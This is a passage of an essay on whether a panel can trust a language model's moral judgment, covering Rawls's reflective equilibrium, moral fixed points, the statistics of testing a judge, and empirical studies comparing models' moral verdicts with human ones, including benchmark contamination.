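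Having all four marks would not show that a language model's moral judgment can be trusted. Rawls calls the marks necessary conditions for expecting someone to come to know something, and he bases this on experience. That experience is of humans, whose intelligence and wide knowledge usually come with a childhood, a body and other people to answer to. Nobody has comparable experience of what the marks indicate in a language model.

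### Reflective equilibrium and its critics

By 1971 Rawls had turned the method into what he called reflective equilibrium, the state we reach by adjusting principles and judgments until they fit each other. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, warns that much more than the name changed. The panel of competent judges largely disappeared, and Rawls wrote that for the purposes of his book only the reader's and the author's views counted. He also came to allow considered judgments at every level of generality, from single cases to first principles.

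He still discarded judgments that people made hesitantly, or when they were upset or stood to gain. These filters can exclude useful judgments. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, suggests that people may sometimes detect a gross wrong better when they are outraged than when they are calm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who also feels a faint, unsure attraction to liberty and equality. If only confident judgments count, this person has to leave out the judgments most likely to improve the rest. The board takes the same risk when it chooses its anchors by how sure its members feel.

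Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* collects objections from three philosophers who thought Rawls's method merely organizes existing opinion. Peter Singer asked why our moral judgments should test a theory at all, when they may well come from "discarded religious systems" or from customs that once helped a group to survive. R. M. Hare accused Rawls of relying on "a cosy unanimity" with his readers. He argued that if we check a theory against what people think they ought to do, we end up with anthropology. Hare had been a prisoner of war of the Japanese, and Kuklick's *John Rawls and R. M. Hare* (2022) reports that he wrote that the cultural differences he had seen ended his belief in an objective moral standard known by intuition. Richard Brandt thought that a firm conviction was no better as evidence than a fiction, and asked why one coherent set of fictions should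 be better than another.

The usual reply distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. In narrow equilibrium we fit principles to the judgments we already have and smooth out a few irregularities. In wide equilibrium, the kind Rawls thought mattered for moral philosophy, we also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and may end up somewhere quite different. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop this reply, added background theories about such things as the nature of persons and the role of morality in society. These must rest at least partly on different judgments from the ones that support our principles. Otherwise they would give no new support, like Roxanne's second gauge on the same float. Daniels held that we could in principle revise even the judgment that it is wrong to inflict pain gratuitously, though only if our whole outlook changed enormously. (Some philosophers hold,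 on the contrary, that the concepts in certain moral truths put them beyond revision.)

Weissbord doesn't think this is enough. The background theories rest on considered judgments too, and if we trust them because they lead to principles we like, we are back to mere coherence. Singer later complained that a method wide enough to absorb every criticism is close to empty. Brandt wanted to choose moral principles by consulting desires that had survived criticism by facts and logic. In an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Daniels fairly replies that the society that shaped our moral judgments also shaped those desires. His reply shows that Brandt's starting point is no freer of social influence than ours, but not that our judgments are reliable.

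Wide equilibrium does let people improve on a bad starting point. Daniels gives the example of people who at first think that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Some of them change their minds when they notice that everyone ages, so a rule applied over whole lifetimes need not treat anyone worse than anyone else. The board's test doesn't allow for this kind of revision, because when the model's verdict differs from the answer key, the board marks the model wrong and leaves the key unchanged.

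## Are some moral truths firm enough to test a judge against?

Leaving the answer key unchanged would be reasonable if some of its answers could not be wrong. In 2014 the philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argued that a range of moral claims, which they call moral fixed points, are true by virtue of the concepts in them, much as the concept of a bachelor makes it true that no bachelor is married. If they are right, the board has something close to ground truth for part of its test, because those answers depend on what wrongness is rather than on how the members feel.

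### The fixed points

Their examples include these, in slightly shortened form:

- It is wrong to kill another person for recreation.
- It is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you.
- It is wrong to break a promise that someone is relying on merely for convenience.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and costs very little.
- It is wrong to satisfy a mild desire if this means killing many innocent people.

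"Wrong" here is short for "pro tanto wrong", meaning that something counts against the act, but other considerations might outweigh it. The claims apply only to beings like us, who are mortal and can feel pain, in a world like ours. The broken promise on the board's test is a clear instance, since the neighbour is relying on the lift and the only reason to break the promise is that the film is more fun. The list doesn't mention animals, so it doesn't cover the burning cat, but Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say it is incomplete.

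They think of a concept as an abstract way of thinking about things, with an essence that settles what it applies to. "Killing for recreation is wrong" is a conceptual truth if the essence of the concept of wrongness makes that concept apply to every such killing. Conceptual truths need not be obvious. For example, it may be a conceptual truth that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, but this was far from obvious to philosophers before 1963.

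Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give four marks of a conceptual truth, which they treat as evidence and not as proof:

1. If the claim is true, it is true necessarily.
2. It has framework status, which means that it helps to fix the boundaries of a subject. A code that allowed killing for recreation would not be a rival morality, but a code of some other kind.
3. People who understand the claim are bewildered when someone denies it.
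4. We can know it just by understanding the concepts in it.

On this view, a person who denies a fixed point has a conceptual deficiency, and often a moral one too. She may lack the concept of wrongness, be confused about it, or fail to see what it implies. So if the model's answer was that the woman may stay home and watch the film, the board could treat this as a sign that the model had not properly understood the question.

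The view also offers a reply to Street. She assumes that our moral concepts rule out very little, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to the true morality. If the fixed points are conceptual truths, every possible morality for beings like us contains them, and we did not need luck to get those right. In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau still defend the fixed points and add to them the requirement to protect one's children from lethal danger.

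### Do error theorists understand the word "wrong"?

Moral error theorists think that moral judgments are meant to describe moral facts and that there are no such facts. They conclude that nothing is wrong, not even torture, so they deny every fixed point. They have often spent years thinking about what "wrong" means, and Ingram (2015) argues in *The Moral Fixed Points* that they aren't conceptually deficient. They agree with Cuneo and Shafer-Landau about what moral claims mean, but disagree about whether anything in the world makes those claims true.

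Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that error theorists rely on a bad method that leads them to give up very evident moral claims for the sake of controversial philosophical ones. Ingram thinks the method is ordinary. You organize your intuitions, look for a theory that vindicates them, and revise the theory if it fails. If no revision works, you conclude that the intuitions were mistaken. Philosophers have come to deny free will and the reality of time in the same way. If error theorists understand their moral concepts and still deny the fixed points, the fixed points are probably not conceptual truths.

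Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, explain where they think the proposal goes wrong. A Christian might hold that no faith counts as Christianity unless it teaches that God rewards benevolence. But concepts alone can't make it true that God rewards benevolence, since God might not exist. At most they make it true that if God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. In the same way, the concept of wrongness guarantees at most that if anything is wrong, killing people for recreation is. An error theorist can accept that. She can also explain the bewilderment, because error theory is emotionally hard to accept whether or not it is true. (Streumer has defended an error theory himself, and argued that nobody can believe it, including him.)

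The claim that unmarried men are bachelors is true without the condition "if anything is a bachelor". Evers and Streumer answer that being a bachelor takes nothing more than being an unmarried man, whereas an act can be wrong only if there is such a thing as wrongness. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could deny that wrongness requires anything extra of the world, but then they would have to answer the case of the anti-moralist. He has a concept that guides his life as "wrong" guides ours, but it applies to stopping people from killing for recreation. If our concept alone makes our fixed points true, his should make his true too. The board would then be certain about what counts as wrong but have no reason to use the concept of wrongness instead of his.

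Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, defends the fixed points against Ingram by separating everyday moral thought from theory. He argues that error theorists recognise as well as anyone that torturing children for fun is wrong, and deny it only when they theorise. He suggests that they have a "meta-conceptual" deficiency, caused by a stubborn attachment to a scientific picture of the world with as few kinds of thing in it as possible. Ingram (2018), in *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?*, replies that rejecting an intuition is misconduct only if the intuition is correct, which is the point in dispute. He adds that a moral error theorist could believe that conscious experience lies outside the natural world, and such a person could hardly be stubbornly attached to naturalism.

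Ingram seems to have the stronger argument here, because the original charge was that error theorists could not apply moral concepts competently, and Kyriacou has conceded that they can.

Even the four marks together may not guarantee truth. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* takes five principles for comparing populations from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One is that, other things being equal, a population in which everyone is equally well off is better than a population of the same size in which everyone is worse off than that. According to the paper, the other four are more complicated but just as hard to deny, and all five bear the marks about as well as Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's examples do. Yet Arrhenius has shown that the five cannot all be true. The paper argues that our concept of goodness may therefore be contradictory, in which case nothing is good or bad. Even if a board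 rejects that conclusion, it could not put all five principles on its answer key without making it impossible for a judge with consistent views to agree with the whole key.

Bewilderment at those who disagree is an especially weak sign of a firm moral truth. Koon's Transarcturians would presumably be bewildered by anyone who saw nothing wrong with walking in the forbidden forests.

### Testing whether a judge has the concept

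The board can treat a fixed point as a truth that the judge ought to know, or use it to test whether the judge understands moral words. The objection from Evers and Streumer threatens the first use, at least if the board wants the concept to guarantee that the claim is true. It doesn't threaten the second, because the board can begin each question with "if anything is wrong". An error theorist will then give the expected answers. The anti-moralist, who has a different concept, will give the opposite answers. His opinion of the macaque experiment won't help the board, because it won't be about what the board calls wrong.

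One unexpected answer would not prove that a judge lacked the concept. In *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, Wikforss discusses an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and has read on the internet that there are no vixens. He therefore doubts that all vixens are vixens. Williamson says that Peter still understands every word of the sentence, because his odd theory doesn't stop him from using the words normally everywhere else. Williamson concludes that no single sentence can be a decisive test of understanding. Wikforss agrees, but argues that understanding a word must still involve accepting a good many of the ordinary claims made with it. This favours a set of questions over one, and a board that gets one strange answer should ask for the reasoning before it fails the judge.

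*A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* similarly holds that competence with a concept only puts a person in a position to recognise the truths that follow from it. She may still fail to recognise them because of a bad theory, an untrustworthy guru or plain immorality, and the board would usually want to know about any of these.

The board learns much less from a pass than from a failure. Someone can know what "prime" means, and that 7 is prime and 8 isn't, without being able to tell whether 2,021 is prime.

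### The price of certainty

The likelihood ratio shows how little a pass is worth. Suppose a good judge answers each fixed-point question correctly with probability 0.999, and a poor judge does so with probability 0.99. If the answers are independent, twenty passes give a ratio of

(0.999 ÷ 0.99)²⁰ ≈ 1.2

in favour of the good judge. A board member who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now be about 55% confident that the judge is good. The twenty questions in the board's original calculation gave a ratio of about 9,800, because the poor judge there got two in five wrong. To reach that figure with fixed points, the board would need more than a thousand independent questions, and it would struggle to write them.

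A miss would still be much stronger evidence, dividing the odds that the judge is good by ten, but the board will rarely see one. A poor judge passes all twenty about 82% of the time, and a good one about 98% of the time.

Fixed points are very good for detecting gross incompetence. A judge that answered yes or no at random would get all twenty right only about once in a million attempts. A board should therefore include some of them as a minimum requirement, but it can't use them to rank the judges that pass.

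To separate good judges from adequate ones, the board needs questions that adequate judges sometimes get wrong. The board's members are more likely to get these wrong too. Suppose they choose harder yes-or-no cases, on which good and poor judges score 95% and 60% as in the original calculation, and one in ten of the board's own answers is mistaken. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the board's, a good judge will match the board's answers 86% of the time and a poor one 58%. On twenty questions, a good judge will average about seventeen matches, and is about 30 times as likely as a poor judge to get exactly seventeen.

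So the board can learn far more from a key with two wrong answers in twenty than from a perfect key made of fixed points. But this depends heavily on the judge's errors being independent of the board's. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes, they will raise its score on the harder test.

### What the fixed points leave open

Adding more fixed points would not help much with the macaques, because philosophers word these claims to leave out almost anything that could count on the other side. They use phrases such as "for recreation", "just because they have inconvenienced you" and "costs very little", and so nearly everyone agrees. If we drop the phrase about inconvenience and ask whether the police may torture a kidnapper to find a child before she suffocates, people start to disagree.

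Two judges who accept every fixed point on the list could still disagree about whether a doctor may give a lethal injection to a woman with advanced motor neurone disease who asks for one. Both would agree that there is a serious reason against killing a person, and that the doctor has a reason to relieve her distress and to respect what she wants.

Rough numbers can illustrate this, though not every moral theory treats reasons as things we can add up. Suppose the first judge gives the objection to killing a weight of 3 and the woman's suffering and request a combined weight of 5, while the second judge reverses the two numbers. When someone kills for recreation, neither judge sees any reason in favor, so the first finds 3 against the act and 0 for it, and the second finds 5 against and 0 for. Both call it wrong, and they would agree on any number of similar questions, because any positive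 weight against the act gives the same answer. Only a case like the woman's, where there are reasons on both sides, shows that their weights differ.

A few fixed points do compare one consideration with another. The claim about killing many innocent people to satisfy a mild desire rules out a judge who gives almost no weight to other people's lives, but it rules out little else. The board could rule out more judges by choosing settled cases with serious considerations on both sides. For example, it might ask whether the woman who promised her neighbour a lift may break that promise because her own child has a burst appendix and she needs to take the child to hospital. A judge who puts promises above everything would get this wrong, although he would correctly answer every question about breaking promises for convenience.

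Each such case narrows the range of weights a certified judge could have. But as the two sides come closer to balancing, the members begin to disagree about the answer, and the case can no longer serve as an anchor. They would run out of anchors well before they reached a case as evenly balanced as the macaque case.

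## How closely do language models match human moral judgments?

Researchers have been testing language models in roughly the board's way for several years. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and concluded that the tests mainly measure whether a model can match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. Models often score well. How much these scores should impress the board depends on whose judgments the researchers used and how they handled disagreement among those people.

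### Delphi

The first large attempt to match human moral judgments with a language model was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. A visitor typed in a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as "it's bad".

Delphi's builders trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of social norms. The rest came from Moral Stories, a set of short narratives; Social Bias Frames, which covers prejudiced remarks; and ETHICS, a benchmark that supplied 21,000 deliberately clear-cut cases. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, had labelled all four datasets. These workers were mostly educated, white and American. The project's first paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), explains that the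 Norm Bank kept their labels unchanged. The builders then added reworded versions of the material. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled the new sentence as false.

The researchers started from a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Earlier work had already trained it on common-sense questions. Moral judgments depend on such knowledge. For example, a model needs to know that electric sockets are dangerous to judge whether a child may poke one with a coin. About three days of further training on the Norm Bank taught it to label a situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and to add a phrase such as "it's rude".

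Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the project in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They report that Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8% of examples outside its training data, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model. The older GPT-3 scored 60.2%, but 82.8% when given some sample answers, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from having learned what kind of answer the workers expected. The scores are based on 1,000 test questions, with three crowdworkers judging whether each answer was plausible. This method may slightly inflate the scores, because it is easier to accept an answer as plausible than to arrive at it yourself.

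Delphi's judgments also changed with context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. In a set of 259 such situations, adding a detail always shifted Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, but by the right amount only about three quarters of the time.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how visitors soon got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts without much effort. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and its verdict became negative only at $15 billion. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes before asking a question.

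These failures are compatible with 92.8% accuracy because the Norm Bank is mostly about friends, families and workplaces. It contains few questions about extreme cases such as genocide for the greater good, whereas visitors looked for questions that the system would answer badly. A board that wrote twenty ordinary questions could miss the same kind of fault, and would do better to ask some people to try to make the model fail.

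Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to find out where the crowd had taught it something wrong. They combined 38 rights from the Declaration with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi erred on 1.3% of the statements overall, and on about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead, the overall rate fell to 0.2%, which suggests that Delphi had often treated the original statements as descriptions of the world. They then collected new judgments on 78,131 questions that visitors had asked on the public site, mostly about race, gender and other social identities. Retraining on these judgments cut the original 1.3% error rate to 0.7%.

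### Whose judgment was it?

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi presented averaged crowd opinion as ethical judgment. Visitors saw "it's wrong" rather than "most American crowdworkers would call this wrong". The critics also doubted that anyone could say what would make the Norm Bank a good sample of the situations that call for moral judgment. Some of its labels aren't about morality. For example, Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice. Whether I should do my homework may depend on my desires, my goals or the rules, and the critics thought only a question about the rules could count as ethical.

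Jiang and colleagues answer most of this in their 2025 paper, although they don't present it as a reply to Talat. They say they included both moral norms and social conventions on purpose, and cite psychologists who think there is no coherent line between the two. This doesn't explain the soy milk example, which is neither. On the main charge, they say they designed Delphi to predict people's judgments and not to prescribe a "moral truth", that they don't necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

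That is a fair defence of the research, but accepting it means giving up most of what would interest the board. If Delphi predicts what American crowdworkers would say about an everyday situation, then the 92.8% figure measures how well it predicts their answers. The board would still need a reason to think the crowdworkers were right, and another to extend the result to questions that would have divided them.

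Jiang and colleagues also present Delphi as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 procedure, which seems generous. The Norm Bank records the views of anyone who took the job, competent or not, often about a situation described in a few words, and Delphi produces more verdicts, not principles. They concede that Delphi completes only one side of reflective equilibrium. They built an experimental version that adds ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. This version did 3.7% better on hostile questions from the public site and 2% worse on the Norm Bank.

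### A correlation of 0.95

In a short 2023 article, *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's average ratings, for a while the best-known number in this field. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings lay on a straight line. After showing the model 16 scenarios as examples, the researchers had it rate 464 others, taken from five earlier psychology papers, on a scale from very immoral to very moral. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a waiter to saving someone from an oncoming car. In the one dataset that allowed the comparison, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for men and women and for different age groups.

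A correlation this high is easier to get than it looks. Suppose people rate half of the scenarios at about +3 and the other half at about −3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. Now take a model that can only tell good deeds from bad ones, and rates every good deed +3 and every bad deed −3. Its correlation with the human averages would be

3 ÷ √(3² + 1²) ≈ 0.95

The real scenarios were more evenly spread than this, and GPT-3.5 did more than sort them into two groups. But when a test includes both rescues and assaults, a judge can score very well without making fine distinctions.

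A model can also exaggerate consistently and still correlate perfectly with people, for example by doubling every human rating. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), communication researcher Matthew Grizzard and his team compared ratings of 60 situations by GPT-3.5 and the later GPT-4o with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated bad actions as worse than people did, and good actions as better. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

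Other critics focused on the proposal in the article's title. Long and Laskowski (2024) argued in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that moral psychology needs human subjects. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that small changes in wording could greatly change people's ratings while barely changing a model's.

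The main problem for the board is averaging. If half of the raters think an act very good and half think it very bad, its average rating is zero, the same as for an act that nobody cares about either way. A model that rated the macaque experiment as morally neutral could therefore match the average of a deeply divided board while agreeing with none of its members. Dillion and colleagues called their result "just one anecdote", warned that a model tends to reduce many people's views to a single opinion, and expected it to do worse where intuitions compete. Some of their own scenarios supported this. GPT-3.5 didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, though people did, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

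### Advice that readers prefer

Dillion and colleagues later stopped comparing ratings and asked people what they thought of the models' answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments published in 2025. In one, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5 slightly above those written by other people. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They considered GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

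The study measured perceived quality, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better ethicist than Appiah. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it wrongheaded to assume that crowdworkers casually reading an answer are more reliable than Appiah, who has thought about it for a long time. A reader might well reject advice at first and accept it a week later.

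GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which The Decoder gives as a partial explanation of its ratings. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's answers to moral questions above answers by university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, likewise attributed the result to writing style.

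Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, dealt with both complaints to some extent. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that the two would sound alike, and they recruited academics and clergy as well as business students and members of the public. All the dilemmas came from columns published after the model's release. Readers who didn't know the source preferred the model's advice in 57% of choices. The experts preferred it in 55.5%, but only eleven of them made this comparison, so the uncertainty range, from about a third to three quarters, includes a clear preference for either source.

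Meincke and colleagues asked which advice was more useful, but useful advice can be wrong. Someone deciding whether to report a colleague might learn a lot from two letters that reach opposite conclusions. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade you that its ethical advice is good. The board would have this problem if it judged the model's verdict on the macaques by how persuasive its essay was.

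In a further experiment with 642 people, 72.6% of choices favoured a human adviser when participants had read only the dilemma. The figure was 53.2% among people who had read both pieces of advice and knew which came from the AI. Reading a few paragraphs of advice therefore removed much of people's reluctance to choose the AI, although nobody had checked whether the advice was correct.

### Newer models on ordinary cases

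In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested three models that were among the strongest at the end of 2025, using 500 short items from the ETHICS benchmark. An item might ask whether an action is wrong, whether an excuse for neglecting a duty is reasonable, or which of two outcomes is better. Three people from a pool of five answered each item, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the majority answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority on 88.9% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. Claude matched it on 94% of the items about excuses but only 82% of those about justice, which concern what people deserve or may reasonably expect.

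The human annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. Comparing the models' figure with this one doesn't show that the models have reached the human level, because their figure measures agreement with a majority, which is usually easier to match than a single person.

The human figure also tells us roughly how many items were contested. If three people answer every yes-or-no question and any two of them agree 88.1% of the time, then all three agree on about 82% of the questions and split two to one on the other 18%. A model could score 88.9% overall by matching the key equally often on both kinds of question. It could also do so by matching 98% of the unanimous answers and only 47% of the divided ones, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. The overall score can't tell the board which of these it has. (Machidon and colleagues also collected reasons, and found that models and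 people often gave different reasons for the same verdict.)

### Where people disagree

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, did separate the cases. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma came with about 32 verdicts from other users, on average. The researchers reworded the dilemmas, put each one to a model as many times as there were human verdicts, and calculated

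gap = | share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that did |

If 60% of people and 95% of the model's answers call an act acceptable, the gap is 0.35. Across all dilemmas, the average gap was 0.25 for the best individual models and 0.22 for a panel of different models. The gap was small where more than 90% of people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, it rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel. This happened because even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

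Models match people on settled cases and stop matching them on contested ones, but part of this decline follows from how the researchers measured it. A judge who always sides firmly with the majority has a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. A wise board member with a firm opinion would also have a gap of 0.5 on an evenly divided case. The result therefore shows that users can't tell from the models' answers how divided people are, but it doesn't show that the models judge contested cases badly.

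Russo and colleagues improved the fit by 64.3% by giving the models values that people tend to mention when discussing the topic. A model prompted this way represents the disagreement more accurately, which could be useful to the board, but it doesn't help anyone decide which side is right.

Other researchers have found the same firmness. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested models on dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney, and the models tended to make a single recommendation where people remained divided. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, though not always in the cases where people were undecided. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) reports a trolley problem with three options, which split bilingual students 27%, 34% and 39%. ChatGPT and Claude both chose to flip a switch, as 34% of the students had.

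Models can also exaggerate a preference that most people share. The Moral Machine is a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), Ahmad and Takemoto gave its dilemmas to 52 models. People's preference for sparing the larger of two groups had a strength of 0.6, which means they chose to save it about 80% of the time. GPT-4's preference had a strength above 0.9, which means it did so more than 95% of the time. The preference for sparing people who obey traffic law had a strength of 0.3 in humans and 0.6 in GPT-4. Most people would see nothing alarming in any one of GPT-4's answers, but a fleet of cars that followed them would almost always spare the larger group, even though people's preference for doing so is moderate.

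MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the research, describes a 2023 study with 1,367 scenarios in which most models chose the common-sense action in clear cases and expressed uncertainty in ambiguous ones. So models aren't always firm on contested cases, and their firmness may depend on the model and on how researchers ask the question.

Models also disagree with one another. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models on 100 scenarios. When the models answered without reasoning first, all five gave the same verdict on 79. The other 21 were mostly familiar philosophical disputes, such as whether to torture a terrorist to find a bomb or to edit the genes of human embryos. When the models reasoned first, they agreed more on those 21, but one model now dissented on four of the 79. A board that certified all five models on settled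 cases might well get conflicting advice about the macaques, and the certification would not help it decide which model to follow.

### Which people?

All these scores depend on whose judgments the models are compared with. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. The models ranked the types of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as the public. On average they were harsher about cruelty, unfairness and bullying, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and acts that people find degrading. The biggest difference was over loyalty, for example when an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train models to value.

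He also found that each company's larger and more capable models tended to be further from the average American. Ahmad and Takemoto found the opposite with self-driving cars, where larger models were closer to human preferences, so there is probably no general trend. Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret. If more capable models give less weight to loyalty than the public does, either the models or the public could be wrong, and comparing their judgments can't show which.

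Agreement with human judgments also varies by language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models generally did best in English, even when the researchers had collected the human judgments in Chinese or separately in each language. A hospital in Cairo that relied on a model's English results could therefore overestimate how well the model does in Arabic, even on settled cases.

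Models are also uneven at predicting people's moral views in different countries. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a study in which researchers asked several models how an average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about moral values, then compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries and underestimated it elsewhere. Their estimates were furthest off for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and using local languages did not remove the bias.

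### What each score counts

| Study | Cases | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (Delphi) | 1,000 everyday situations | Crowdworkers found the verdicts plausible |
| Dillion and colleagues, 2023 | 464 scenarios | Ratings rose and fell with people's average ratings |
| Dillion and colleagues, 2025 | 50 advice-column dilemmas | Readers thought the advice was good |
| Meincke and colleagues | 20 advice-column dilemmas | Readers, including a few experts, found the advice useful |
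| Machidon and colleagues | 500 short items | Verdicts matched the majority of three annotators |
| Russo and colleagues | 1,618 personal dilemmas | Answers divided as forum users did |
| Kirgis | 116 descriptions of bad behaviour | Ratings were close to the American average |

The scores in the table measure either agreement with a crowd or approval by readers. They don't measure agreement with experts' verdicts, since the academics and clergy only said which advice they found useful, and Appiah's column was used as the rival advice. They also don't measure correctness on contested cases, for which the researchers had no known correct answers.

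## What does agreement show when the cases are in the training data?

Many of the questions behind these scores were public before the models were tested, often with the answers attached. A model may therefore match people's verdicts because those verdicts were in its training data. Researchers call it contamination when training data includes test questions or close copies of them.

A model is especially likely to pick up verdicts on settled moral cases from its training text. People rarely describe a man setting fire to a cat for fun without condemning him, and words such as "cruelty" and "murder" already imply that an act is wrong. Training text covers contested cases too, but writers disagree about those, so there is no single answer for a model to pick up.

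The standard dilemmas also have decades of published commentary, and benchmarks have answer keys. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), which examines ways of repairing contaminated tests, reprints a moral question and its answer from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. In the question, one character leaves a hotel iron on because the housekeepers will eventually deal with it, and another abandons their family in a midlife crisis. The answer is that both act wrongly. The question and answer are now online in one more place. For one repair method, a language model wrote a replacement question asking for the philosophical definition of moral wrongness, which is not settled, and a human expert rejected the model's answer.

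New tests often reuse old material. The 100 scenarios in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* draw on well-known work by Philippa Foot, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Peter Singer, among others. After training a model on text, developers also reward it for answers that people approve of. On settled cases, these are usually the answers the test marks correct, so the model has in effect practised for the test. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that models are approaching the maximum score on moral benchmarks and that test material in the training data could invalidate the results.

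Contamination can make a good record nearly worthless. Take the good and poor judges from the board's original calculation, who get 95% and 60% of settled cases right, and suppose that each can recall the answers to 90% of the questions. They use their own judgment only on the remaining 10%. The good judge then matches the board with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.995, and the poor judge with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.96. Twenty matches give a likelihood ratio of

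(0.995 ÷ 0.96)²⁰ ≈ 2

in favour of the good judge, instead of 9,800. Five matches on questions that neither judge could have seen would give about 10.

### Memory, familiarity and rules

A model that has memorized a passage word for word can repeat its verdict, but that doesn't help it judge a new case. A model may instead be familiar with a type of case. For example, it may have been trained on hundreds of stories about promises to sick neighbours, and give the usual answer to anything that looks like one. It will be right about a new case as long as the case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. A model that has learned a general rule, such as that you may not let someone down badly for a little fun, can apply it to cases that look nothing like those it learned from. It will go wrong only if the rule is wrong or it misapplies the rule.

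All three models would give the board's answer about the chemotherapy appointment. To tell them apart, the board has to change the case.

The trolley problem is good to practise on because it is so familiar. In its best-known version, a runaway trolley will kill five people on the track ahead unless you pull a lever, which sends it down a side track where it will kill one person. Most people say that you may pull the lever. Now suppose the board adds a sentence saying that the track ahead climbs a steep slope before it reaches the five, and that the trolley will certainly stop on the slope. The usual answer is now clearly wrong, because pulling the lever would kill one person and save nobody, even though almost all of the wording is the same.

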